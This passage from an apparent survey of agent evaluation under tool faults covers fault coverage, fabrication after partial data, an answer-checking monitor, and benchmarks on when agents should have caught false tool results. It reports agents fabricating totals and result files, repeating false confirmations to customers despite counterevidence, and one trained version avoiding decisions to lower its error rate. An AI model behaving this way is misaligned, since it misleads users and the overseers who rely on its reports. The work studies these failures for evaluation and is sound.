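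A pass doesn't prove that the run reached the branch. An agent that looks up the order and immediately transfers the customer might pass without reaching it, if the policy allows the transfer. Jiang and colleagues therefore measure coverage separately, as the share of planned branches that at least one run reached. If a test has 50 planned branches and an agent reaches 42, the agent's coverage is 42 out of 50, regardless of its pass rate. Another agent may reach different branches on the same test.

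They don't publish this count for their own models. Their latest version passed 94.1% of the cases, compared with 96.8% for GPT-5.4, but these figures don't show how many branches either model reached, or whether the failures came from missing a branch or mishandling it. The count also treats a branch as covered after a single arrival, so an agent that checks the refund status in one run out of 100 gets the same coverage for that branch as one that checks every time.

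### What happens if evaluators drop the unfired runs

An evaluator studying how an agent handles a fault may reasonably exclude runs in which the fault didn't fire. Excluding them causes a problem when the agent's behaviour determines whether the fault fires.

In an invented example, the refund-status tool is set to return an error after `issue_refund` times out. A careful agent checks the status in 90 of 100 runs, and a careless one in 40. Each agent responds wrongly to 20% of the errors it receives, for example by sending the refund again.

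| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Checked the status, so the fault fired | 90 | 40 |
| Failed after the fault | 18 | 8 |
| Failures as a share of runs with the fault | 20% | 20% |
| Failures after the fault as a share of all runs | 18% | 8% |
| Skipped the check | 10 | 60 |
| Skipped the check or failed after the fault | 28 | 68 |

If the evaluator drops the runs in which the fault never fired, the two agents look equal, although the careless one skipped the check 60 times. If the evaluator divides by all 100 runs but doesn't count a skipped check as a failure, the careless agent looks better, with a failure rate of 8% against 18%, because it got far enough to fail in fewer runs. If a skipped check counts as a failure, the careless agent fails 68 runs and the careful one 28.

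CARE produced a real case of a low error rate that came from avoiding decisions. Besides applying the pass rule, Jiang and colleagues also inspect the transcripts to measure the share of runs with a confirmed error of any kind. One experimental version, trained on a few hundred corrected decisions with direct preference optimization, began handing conversations to a human in the first turn. Jiang and colleagues explain that this left few decisions to get wrong. The inspection found errors in 1.88% of this version's runs, but it passed only 15.1% of the test cases. The version that the team deployed had errors in 1.97% of its runs and passed 94.1% of the test cases.

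Evaluators should therefore report both the total number of runs and the number that reached the branch. For the careful agent, 90 of 100 runs reached the branch, and 18 of those 90 failed. For the careless agent, 40 of 100 reached it, and 8 of those 40 failed. Evaluators should also judge the runs that missed the branch separately, because skipping the check isn't always wrong. An agent that passes the case to a human right after the timeout never calls the broken status tool, and it hasn't harmed the customer.

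The number of runs that reach the fault also affects precision. With 8 failures in 40 such runs, the careless agent's true failure rate after the fault could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. To collect 30 runs that reach the fault, an evaluator needs about 75 runs of the careless agent but only 34 of the careful one.

Even the two rates of 20% may not describe equally hard situations. The careless agent might check the status only when the customer sounds doubtful, so its 40 runs could differ from the other agent's 90. Kraishan acknowledges a similar limit for the missing tool and the renamed argument, because he analysed only runs in which the agent's own choices led it to the fault. For some comparisons, he paired two models on the same task and fault, which makes the tasks comparable but still leaves out cases in which one of the models never encountered the fault.

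Evaluators can also start both agents from the same saved conversation, in which the status check has already returned the error, so that every run reaches the branch. Jiang and colleagues do something similar to diagnose mistakes. They replay the exact request that the model received at its first wrong decision and see whether it makes the same mistake again. Starting from a saved conversation tests how the agent responds to the error, but evaluators still need ordinary runs to measure how often it would check the status in the first place.

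### Deciding who caused a missed probe

Some runs miss the branch because the test broke down, and these shouldn't count against the agent. Liu and colleagues wrote a rule for identifying such runs. Each task in their benchmark has six scenarios, most of which include a probe, a planned event such as a conflicting request or a write operation that falsely reports success. The probe counts as unfired if the event never reaches the agent.

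The simulated user keeps a record of the probes it has fired, but Liu and colleagues don't rely on it. A program checks whether each message contains the fixed wording from the script. If the wording is missing, the probe counts as unfired, whatever the record says. A language model acting as judge then looks for the cause:

| Why the probe didn't fire | Did the miss harm the agent's understanding or progress? | Verdict on the simulated user |
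|---|---|---|
| The simulated user ended the session early, refused to continue, broke down or left the script while the agent was still responding | Yes | Fault |
| The same | No | Not applicable |
| The agent crashed, or kept working without ever handing back the turn | Either | Not applicable |
| Something outside the test cut the session short | Either | Not applicable |

The simulated user also may not give the agent a new job just to create an opportunity for a probe, because that would change the task and the agent would be right to treat the job as a genuine instruction. If no opportunity arises, the simulated user must record that.

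In the four configurations that Liu and colleagues present in detail, 96% to 99% of the audited sessions passed the probe coverage check. A session could pass despite missed probes if the misses were harmless or outside the simulated user's control, so the share of sessions in which every probe fired may be lower.

When a broken simulator directly causes a low score, the judge flags the affected part of the result as contaminated. The rule is less helpful for judging the agent, because when the agent crashes or never hands back the turn, the failure counts against neither the simulated user nor the agent. The judge marks the untested scenario "not applicable" and removes it from the denominator, which brings back the bias from dropping unfired runs.

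The benchmark's formula for its collaboration score can make the effect large. An agent gets credit for a scenario only if it passes in at least 75% of the tasks where the scenario came up, and each scenario appears in about twelve tasks on average. An agent that passes in eight of twelve tasks has a rate of 67% and gets no credit. If it had crashed before the probe in two of the four failed tasks, its rate would be eight out of ten, or 80%, and it would get full credit. The crashes may still lower its task-completion score, which a separate check computes from the final state of the files.

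An evaluator can avoid this by removing a run from both denominators only when the simulator, the harness or an outside failure kept the fault from firing. If the agent skipped the call, crashed because of its own actions or never ended its turn, the run stays in the total and counts as not reaching the branch.

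## What do agents do when a tool fails or returns false data?

Once a fault reaches the agent, evaluators can measure whether the agent notices it, what it does next, whether it still completes the task correctly, and what it tells the user. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, if the order lookup returns a lamp price of $48 instead of $80, the agent may issue a $48 refund without error and tell the customer everything is settled.

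### Whether agents notice a fault

Kraishan measured separately whether an agent noticed a problem, whether it acted and whether it recovered. His 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark whose simulated services run as ordinary Python programs. He tested six models, with a reasoning version and a standard version from each of three families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). The reasoning versions deliberate at length before they act.

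Three of the faults he injected were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. The fourth was silent and changed a returned number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Timeouts and silent faults typically occurred at the second step, and missing tools and renamed arguments at the fifth.

To measure whether agents noticed faults, Kraishan had a language model read one tool call, its result and the agent's next message, then decide whether the agent treated the result as a problem. The model wasn't told whether a fault had occurred. Its decisions matched a human's on 86% of the 92 runs that both judged.

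| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run recovered | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not measured | about 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed the three loud faults equally often, although each requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message more than to the content of a result.

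The 58.8% figure for wrong values probably overstates how often agents noticed them, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the runs where the call had worked. If these false alarms occur independently of real detections, agents noticed (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268), or about 44%, of the wrong values. The same correction gives 88% for loud faults.

A run counted as recovered if the simulated services ended in exactly the same state as in a clean run of the same task by the same model. Two clean runs matched in only 63.3% of cases, so that is the baseline for judging recovery rates. The only fault that clearly lowered recovery was a missing tool, which retrying cannot restore.

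Wrong values hardly affected recovery, partly because of the scoring. The fault changed what the agent read but not the services, so an agent that reads a wrong share price and passes it on to the user still counts as recovered.

The repeated calls are also hard to interpret. Most of them used different arguments, and fewer than 2% of faulted runs contained three identical calls in a row. Kraishan didn't count repeats in clean runs, so it isn't clear how many of them the faults caused.

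The reasoning versions detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same. Part of the detection gap may come from how detection was measured, since an agent that corrects a fault without mentioning it counts as not having detected it.

### Fabricated answers after incomplete data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the agent's answer rather than the final state of the system, which doesn't show what the agent told the user. They built a sandbox with real files, databases, a command line and a local web server, and wrote 30 tasks with known correct answers and a way around each fault. Four agents ran each task three times under every applicable fault type, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared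 up on half of all retries, while the other six fault types persisted.

A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value. It counted as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. In one fabricated answer, the agent had received half the rows of a sales file and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for the whole file. The correct total was $48,750.

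Kaynar and colleagues first tried to sort runs by behaviour, such as getting stuck in a retry loop or drifting from the goal. Two judge models agreed on the category in 67% of a sample of runs. When the same judges compared answers with the known result, they agreed 94% of the time.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
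| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine types | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabricated answers as any other fault. To check whether the response's content caused this, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task, the call and the fault's persistence fixed and changed only what the tool returned. In this comparison, agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a refusal.

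The 38.3% probably understates the effect, because Kaynar and colleagues included runs in which the fault didn't alter any data. Of the 324 runs planned with partial data, the fault never fired in 17 and changed nothing in another 84, for instance because the call returned a single row that couldn't be shortened.

Fabrication rates also differed between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 5.5% of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, although they gave correct answers about equally often (67.6% and 62.9%). Llama 3.1 70B fabricated in 18.7% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. Kaynar and colleagues argue that how an agent fails depends more on the fault type than on the model, but fault type explains only 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model 3.8%, so most of the variance has other sources.

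They attribute fabrication to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives it and bases its answer on that data. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating the call would have returned damaged data again, so an agent that suspected the data needed another source.

When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data. This is compatible with Kraishan's finding that reasoning versions notice less, because the two studies made different comparisons. Kraishan compared two kinds of model and told all of them to work step by step, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning.

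### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) combined with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies these checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs.
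2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows that the agent retrieved.
4. In the remaining cases, a language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

When an answer fails a check, the monitor sends it back to the agent, which can revise it once. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

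With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of this gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. The monitor also requires extra computation. During step-by-step review, it made 6.4 calls to its model per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. At least one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated less with the monitor but also gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers.

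The monitor helped least with partial data, where the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the fourth check, the fabrication rate was 40.7%. Truncated data contains no error message, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with truncated data. The $32,000 total would also pass the recalculation, because it is the correct sum of the rows that the agent received.

### The same error in different parts of the conversation

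An agent's response to a loud fault can also depend on how it receives the fault. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego kept the text of an error the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. They used three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct an argument after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one.

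The error normally appears in the tool's message. The alternatives were to add a sentence of guidance to that message or to restate the error in a note in the user's turn. With the note, the failed call could be kept in the conversation or removed.

The experiments used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The first study began with six of the smaller models. When the error was in the tool's message, five of the six retried the call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time. When the researchers moved the error to a note and deleted the failed call, those five almost always responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors, even without guidance.

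But the same change made some models worse at stopping. With the usual tool message, Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors. When the failed call was deleted and the model was given the note that retrying would not help, it stopped after 2%. When the failed call was kept and the same note followed in a new user turn, it stopped every time. When the failed call was missing from the conversation, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B called a tool again in all 60 cases, despite an explicit instruction not to.

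Woo and colleagues then gave a coding agent six tasks in which it had to fetch data from a service that refused access. They used two models and did 12 runs in each condition. Without the added note, the agent reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 5. With the note in a new user turn, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote such a file.

The form of an injected error is therefore a variable in test design. Suppose one evaluator returns "504 Gateway Timeout" from `issue_refund` and another adds that a retry should succeed. The second evaluator is testing whether the agent follows a hint, and it is a bad hint for a refund. Woo and colleagues advise giving retry guidance only for calls that are safe to repeat.

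A fault plan should therefore specify the exact text of the error, the message in which it appears, and whether the failed call stays in the conversation. The safest choice is to copy the format the agent's harness uses in deployment. If that format isn't settled, the evaluator can run the test with several formats. Woo and colleagues didn't test frontier models, whose behavior may depend less on these details.

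### Separating silence from persistence

Silent and loud faults often differ in more than visibility. Kraishan's missing tool was loud, but it was also impossible to fix by retrying, so its effect on recovery may have come from its persistence. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied visibility and persistence independently. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on their benchmark, ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools.

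Every model attempted each task without a fault and with each of four faults. Each fault was either loud or silent, and either transient or permanent. If several tools could do the same job, the fault affected whichever one the agent called first, so an agent couldn't avoid it by happening to pick a working tool.

Zhu and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent retried successfully, found another route or, where no route existed, stopped and said so. Runs in which the agent never met the fault didn't count. The averages over all models were as follows; the silent rates come from subtracting the published gaps from the loud ones:

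| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Making a fault silent lowered recovery by 54 points when the fault was transient and by 21 points when it was permanent. The second drop was smaller partly because recovery from loud permanent faults was already low. Making a loud fault permanent instead of transient lowered recovery by 43 points. Comparing a brief timeout with a permanently wrong value would mix the two effects and show a difference of 64 points.

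Agents did best when the broken tool had a simple substitute. They did worse when no alternative existed or when the task had many interconnected ways to complete it.

Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary task completion. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with 17.9 more points of clean task completion but only 4.9 more points of recovery. The models come from different developers and differ in much besides size, so this is weak evidence about scaling.

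### Warnings and hints

Warning models that a tool might be wrong helped them detect silent errors in early work, but warnings were less reliable in later studies. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min, Chang and Bisk, 2024) gave language models a deliberately faulty calculator and also tested them on planning for an agent that acts in a physical environment. According to Kraishan's summary, the models often accepted wrong outputs that carried no error signal, but a short disclaimer in the prompt improved detection. In that study, the models had to accept or reject a single output. The later studies placed the false output in the middle of a longer task, where nobody asked the agent to judge it.

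Kraishan added a line asking the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, and detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. An agent that hasn't noticed that rows are missing has no reason to apply the instruction.

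ToolMaze is the exception. Its agents get a longer warning that tools may return unexpected data, with instructions to consider whether all fields are present and the values reasonable, and guidance on when to give up. With transient silent faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.75% of tasks without the warning and 43.25% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 5.75% to 27.75%, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%.

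The more specific wording, the stronger models or the more obvious errors may explain this success. ToolMaze's false results include physically impossible values, contradictory dates and responses to an unrelated question, whereas Kraishan's wrong number might look ordinary. None of these studies varied the wording, the models and the errors separately.

All the recovery rates in the ToolMaze table above come from runs with the warning, so they are likely higher than a deployed agent would achieve without such a warning in its prompt.

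Telling the agent what is wrong has a larger and more consistent effect. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks that have faulty tools but can still be solved. On a sample of 200 tasks, they gave five models a second chance after a failure. A short description of the fault raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten more rounds without a description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents mainly have trouble diagnosing the fault, and that many can deal with it once they know what it is.

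Agents seem to need more than a diagnosis to recover from silent faults in difficult tasks. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), Panthi and Abdelfattah selected 80 such tasks from the two most complex levels of ToolMaze. They used a program to attach a notice to the false result, naming what was wrong and which tools could help. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery*, the notice raised the success rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%, so the agents still failed almost three quarters of the tasks.

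Woo and colleagues also used ToolMaze, but they tested loud faults, which return an error message. Their software recognised these messages and added the note in a new user turn. Success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The same software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because correcting one step rarely changes the final state of a long task.

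### Do silent faults do more harm than loud ones?

Several of these papers present silent faults as the more dangerous kind. The evidence supports this in two respects. Agents are less likely to notice silent faults, with a gap of 32 points in Kraishan's study, and they are more likely to fabricate answers after receiving partial data. Agents in AgentCheck also scored lowest on silent faults.

The results on task completion conflict. Kaynar and colleagues' agents answered correctly in 39.5% of runs with partial data but in only 6.6% of runs with a denied permission, which is a loud fault. In Kraishan's tasks, agents recovered almost equally well from wrong values and timeouts, and did worst when the tool was missing.

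Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* also ranks a loud fault as the worst, in this case rate limits, where a tool refuses a call because it has received too many. The study used 20 tasks in areas such as scheduling and travel, with 80 runs for each fault type. Agents completed 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses and 75 with rate limits, but the difference between two failures and five could easily be chance. The tasks also took only two to five calls on average, and about one call in six met a fault, so many runs probably contained none.

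The results of Tian and colleagues don't show a clear ranking either. The average accuracy of their twelve models for each type of fault works out as follows:

| Fault in ToolBench-X | What goes wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unusual format | 58.1% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its description | 42.3% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 32.6% |
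| Cross-source conflict | Sources are incomplete or disagree | 31.9% |
| Invocation error | The tool receives damaged arguments | 26.0% |

Agents handled output drift best. It carries no error message, but the correct value is still in the response, so it isn't a false result. Among the other faults, agents handled execution failures, which return an error, about as well as conflicts between sources, which mostly don't. Tian and colleagues assigned each fault only to tasks that suited it, so some of these differences may reflect task difficulty.

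After the first failed response, the twelve models called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases. How often a model retried had little to do with its accuracy. Tian and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the model's reaction fits the fault, since retrying helps after a brief timeout but not when the arguments are wrong.

Loud faults can add up when they recur. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) simulates unstable tools by rejecting calls at random. Rejecting 10% of calls noticeably lowered performance at every task length and difficulty, and rejecting 30% lowered it further. Most other experiments here inject one fault per run, so they make loud faults look easier to handle than they would be during an outage. AgentChaos, a fault injector by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), produced drops of up to 50 points, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery*, but it disrupts the connection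 to the language model rather than the tools, so its results can't settle this comparison.

Three differences between the studies explain much of the disagreement. One is how long the fault lasts. A timeout that clears up on the first retry is nearly harmless, but a permission that stays denied may block the task. In Kaynar and colleagues' sandbox, the low score for denied permissions also depended on a rule that stopped agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted the rule, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The higher score doesn't settle whether an evaluator should reward an agent for opening a file that it had no permission to read.

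The two studies also score agents differently. Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated services, which a false statement to the user doesn't change, while Kaynar and colleagues graded the statement itself. An agent that reads a wrong refund status and repeats it to the customer can pass Kraishan's test and fail Kaynar and colleagues' test. A plain success rate would not separate the honest failures in the second study from the fabricated answers, although a customer who is told that the status is unavailable can ask again.

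The tasks also determine how much damage a false value can do. In a task that requires a calculation, the total will be wrong if the tool returns only half the rows. In a booking task, the agent may never use the value that the fault changed. Agents can only recover from a silent fault if something in the run reveals it or another source is available.

These comparisons leave out the most expensive loud fault for the refund agent, a timeout that arrives after the refund has gone through. ToolMaze and ReliabilityBench both return error messages without running the tool, so an agent that always retries promptly would do well on both.

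## When does acting on a false tool result count as the agent's error?

Suppose `issue_refund` returns "Refund issued" although no money moved, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is done. If the agent had no other information, the mistake is understandable. If it had checked the refund's status before replying and found no refund, it disregarded a contradiction in its own prompt. Both runs count equally toward a single failure rate.

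The *SSCBench* benchmark (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in the simulated airline and shop from τ-bench. In one test, a customer asks to change a flight, the injector blocks the update, and the tool still returns `status: success`. The stored reservation is unchanged, which the agent can discover by calling `get_reservation_details`.

An agent *adopts* the fault in a run if it treats the false result as fact at least once, in a message or a later tool call. Adoption alone doesn't show that the agent should have doubted the result.

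### What counts as counterevidence

Information must meet five conditions before He and colleagues count it as counterevidence. The last column gives invented examples for the blocked flight change.

| Condition | Requirement | Information that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the false result | The customer's guess that nothing has changed |
| Entity | It concerns the same reservation | The record of the customer's other booking |
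| Scope | It concerns the state after this update | A copy of the reservation from before the update |
| Independence | The fault didn't alter it to agree with the false result | A status page that the injector has also changed |
| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent already knows, it contradicts the false result | A record that lists the passengers but not the flights |

If the agent reads the reservation after the update and finds the old flights, that record meets all five conditions. If a second update changes the flights before the agent reads the reservation, the record no longer shows whether the first update worked.

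Sufficiency is the hardest condition to judge. In another type of fault, the tool returns the wrong option for an item in a shop order. The shop's product record lists the options of every variant, but the agent can use it to detect the error only once it knows which variant the customer ordered. An evaluator who treated every lookup of the product record as counterevidence would blame agents for missing a contradiction they couldn't yet recognise.

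The response that contains the false value can also contain evidence against it. One type of fault moves the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicts with the outbound date in the same record. The remaining type changes the payment category but leaves the payment's identifier unchanged, so an agent that knows what the identifier refers to can tell the true category.

### The order of events in a run

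SSCBench records four moments in each run:

- Fault delivery (*T_F*) is when the agent receives the false result.
- Evidence arrival (*T_E*) is when the agent has received enough information to contradict it.
- First use (*T_S*) is the first message or call after the fault that depends on the affected fact, whether the agent gets the fact right or wrong.
- First faulty reliance (*T_U*) is when the agent first treats the false value as true.

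A call that only looks up the reservation doesn't count as using the false value. If the agent searches for that value to verify it, the agent has used it but has not wrongly relied on it.

He and colleagues then sort runs by whether the evidence arrived before the first use:

| Class | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre | *T_E* < *T_S* | The agent reads the unchanged reservation, then tells the customer that the flight has changed |
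| Late | *T_S* < *T_E* < ∞ | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then reads the reservation |
| Absent | *T_E* = ∞ | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and never reads the reservation |

The customer gets the same false statement in all three examples, but only the agent in the "pre" example already had evidence that it was false. A run can also be "pre" if the agent reads the reservation and reports the problem instead of adopting the fault.

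The classes depend on first use because every run in which the fact matters has a first use, even if the agent never relies on the false value. In the main results, no evidence arrived between first use and first faulty reliance, so classifying the adopted runs by first faulty reliance would have given the same result.

### How a case gets into the benchmark

He et al. admit a case only if an agent could have obtained the evidence in time. They must find a legal continuation, a sequence of ordinary steps after the false result in which the agent gets the evidence before it first uses that result. The continuation can use only the agent's tools and permissions, and only arguments the agent could know. For the flight change, one call to `get_reservation_details` is enough, because the agent already has the reservation number.

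A clean run, without the fault, can't serve as the continuation because it has no false result to contradict. If He and colleagues find no suitable continuation, they leave the case out, even though one may exist.

Admission shows that the agent could check the tool result, but whether it does depends on the calls it makes. On largely the same flight-change cases, GPT-5.6 Luna obtained the evidence before first using the result in all 29 runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of 30. Even when the same model repeated the same case, the class changed in 11 of 89 groups of runs.

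### What agents did after a false confirmation

The benchmark has 120 cases, 30 for each type of fault. He and colleagues tested five agent configurations: two DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each configuration had to solve the clean version of a case before it got the faulted one. This gave 1,191 faulted runs, and the fault was triggered in 1,189 of them.

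The main analysis uses the first repetition of each case, which includes 141 runs with a blocked flight change. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Configuration | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
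| All runs | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the fault | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Agents used the false result in 101 of the 141 runs. In 17 of these, they had evidence that it was false before they first used it. In 27 they received that evidence afterwards, and in 57 they never received it.

Agents adopted the fault in all 84 runs without timely evidence and in 17 of the 57 runs with timely evidence. This doesn't prove that the evidence prevented adoption, because an agent that checks may be more careful in other ways. A second experiment with the two DeepSeek models supports a causal effect. When He and colleagues made the stored reservation agree with the false confirmation, adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to all 56. So at least some agents had avoided the fault because of what the record contained.

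The counts imply that at least 13 of the 17 runs that ignored timely evidence came from DeepSeek Flash, or about half of the 25 runs in which it had such evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna had timely evidence in 29 runs and adopted the fault once.

In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent received the evidence late, it no longer endorsed the false confirmation at the end. In another 17 runs, the agent had the evidence before it first used the false confirmation but adopted it anyway, and in 14 of these it endorsed the confirmation to the end. He and colleagues distinguish this kind of revision from preventing the error and from repairing its effects. For example, if the agent has already cancelled the customer's hotel for the old dates, a corrected message doesn't restore the booking.

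In every run with a wrong return date or payment category that He and colleagues could classify, the agent received contradicting evidence before it first used the false value. Agents still adopted the false date in all 149 runs and the false category in 89 of 150. An agent has to compare two dates to notice the wrong return date, whereas an unchanged reservation directly contradicts the confirmation. The five conditions don't measure how much inference the evidence requires, so "the agent had counterevidence" can describe either an obvious contradiction or a subtle one.

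### Removing the cue to read back

The test's design affects whether agents check. He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back and repeated the flight-change cases with every configuration except GPT-5.6 Terra. Out of 115 matched runs:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation back | 61 | 18 |
| Evidence arrived before first use | 54 | 0 |
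| Agent adopted the fault | 76 | 115 |

Without the cue, the false confirmation spread in every run, but no agent had timely evidence against it. An evaluator who counted an error only when an agent relied on a false result despite such evidence would report zero errors for the version of the test in which agents did worst.

An example in the conversation can have a similar effect. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tools whose interfaces had changed without notice since an earlier task. Agents read back their next write in 84% of runs when the researchers had written the earlier task and included a step that read the result back, compared with 30% when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. Evaluators who start an agent from a saved conversation should therefore check whether the conversation contains such a step.

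### Can automated judges find the first error?

To classify a run in which the agent adopted the false value, an evaluator has to know when the agent first relied on it. In a study by He and colleagues, three people independently reviewed 120 faulted runs, and a fourth resolved their disagreements. All three reviewers located a first faulty reliance in 86 runs, and they chose the same step in 84 of those.

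He and colleagues then tested automated methods on the 88 runs in which the reviewers had established that step. Two of the methods came from research on why agent runs fail. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs labeled with the decisive mistake, and asked language models to find that mistake. The other method, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), was developed mainly at Microsoft. It generates rules that a run should satisfy and gives a model a log of the violations.

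| Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Language model with the transcript, tool descriptions and policy | 34% |
| The same, plus an explanation of the fault and its counterevidence | 49% |
| Step attribution from the Who&When work | 47% |
| AgentRx, adapted to include that explanation | 51% |
| Rules derived from clean database records | 0% |

The rules in the last row raised an alarm within one step of the correct step in 51% of runs, but never at the correct step itself. A corrupted record can trigger such a rule before the agent has used the record.

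AgentRx looks for the critical failure rather than the first faulty reliance, which may explain some of its misses. Barke and colleagues define the critical failure as the first one from which the run doesn't recover. If an agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then reads the reservation and fixes the problem, the false statement is its first faulty reliance, but the run contains no critical failure.

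The adapted AgentRx also had trouble telling a fault from reliance on it. It reported adoption in 16 of 30 faulted runs where the agent hadn't adopted anything, compared with 8 of 39 clean runs. It detected 93% of adoptions in "pre" runs and 90% in "late" runs but only 9% in "absent" runs, so an evaluator relying on it would overlook most failures of an agent that never checks.

A procedure designed for this benchmark did much better. It lists every later mention of the affected fact, then classifies each one using the definitions for that case. The procedure and the reviewers both found a first faulty reliance in 79 of the 88 runs, and they chose the same step in 75 of those. If the other nine runs count as misses, the agreement rate is 85%.

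Locating errors is also difficult in ordinary failed runs. The best method Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried found 14.2% of the decisive steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same collection of runs. These models found 43% to 52% of the decisive steps in short runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% in long runs (29 steps on average). The percentages for the long runs imply a sample of only 28.

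### Should the agent have checked?

A company that deploys an agent may care that a false value spread, regardless of what the agent could have known. A customer who arrives at the airport for the wrong flight has the same problem in all three classes. A careless agent can also do well on the strict count. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no runs in which it ignored timely evidence, and GPT-5.6 Luna has one, but DeepSeek V4 Pro never read the reservation and so adopted the fault in all 30 runs.

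Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, apply a broader standard, under which an agent fails if it acts on a misleading claim without resolving it against the available evidence and ends up doing the wrong thing. Each of their 55 cases contains such a claim and a way to check it. In one, the user asks the agent to upload a payment report to a particular address, and a notice falsely states that the address is out of date.

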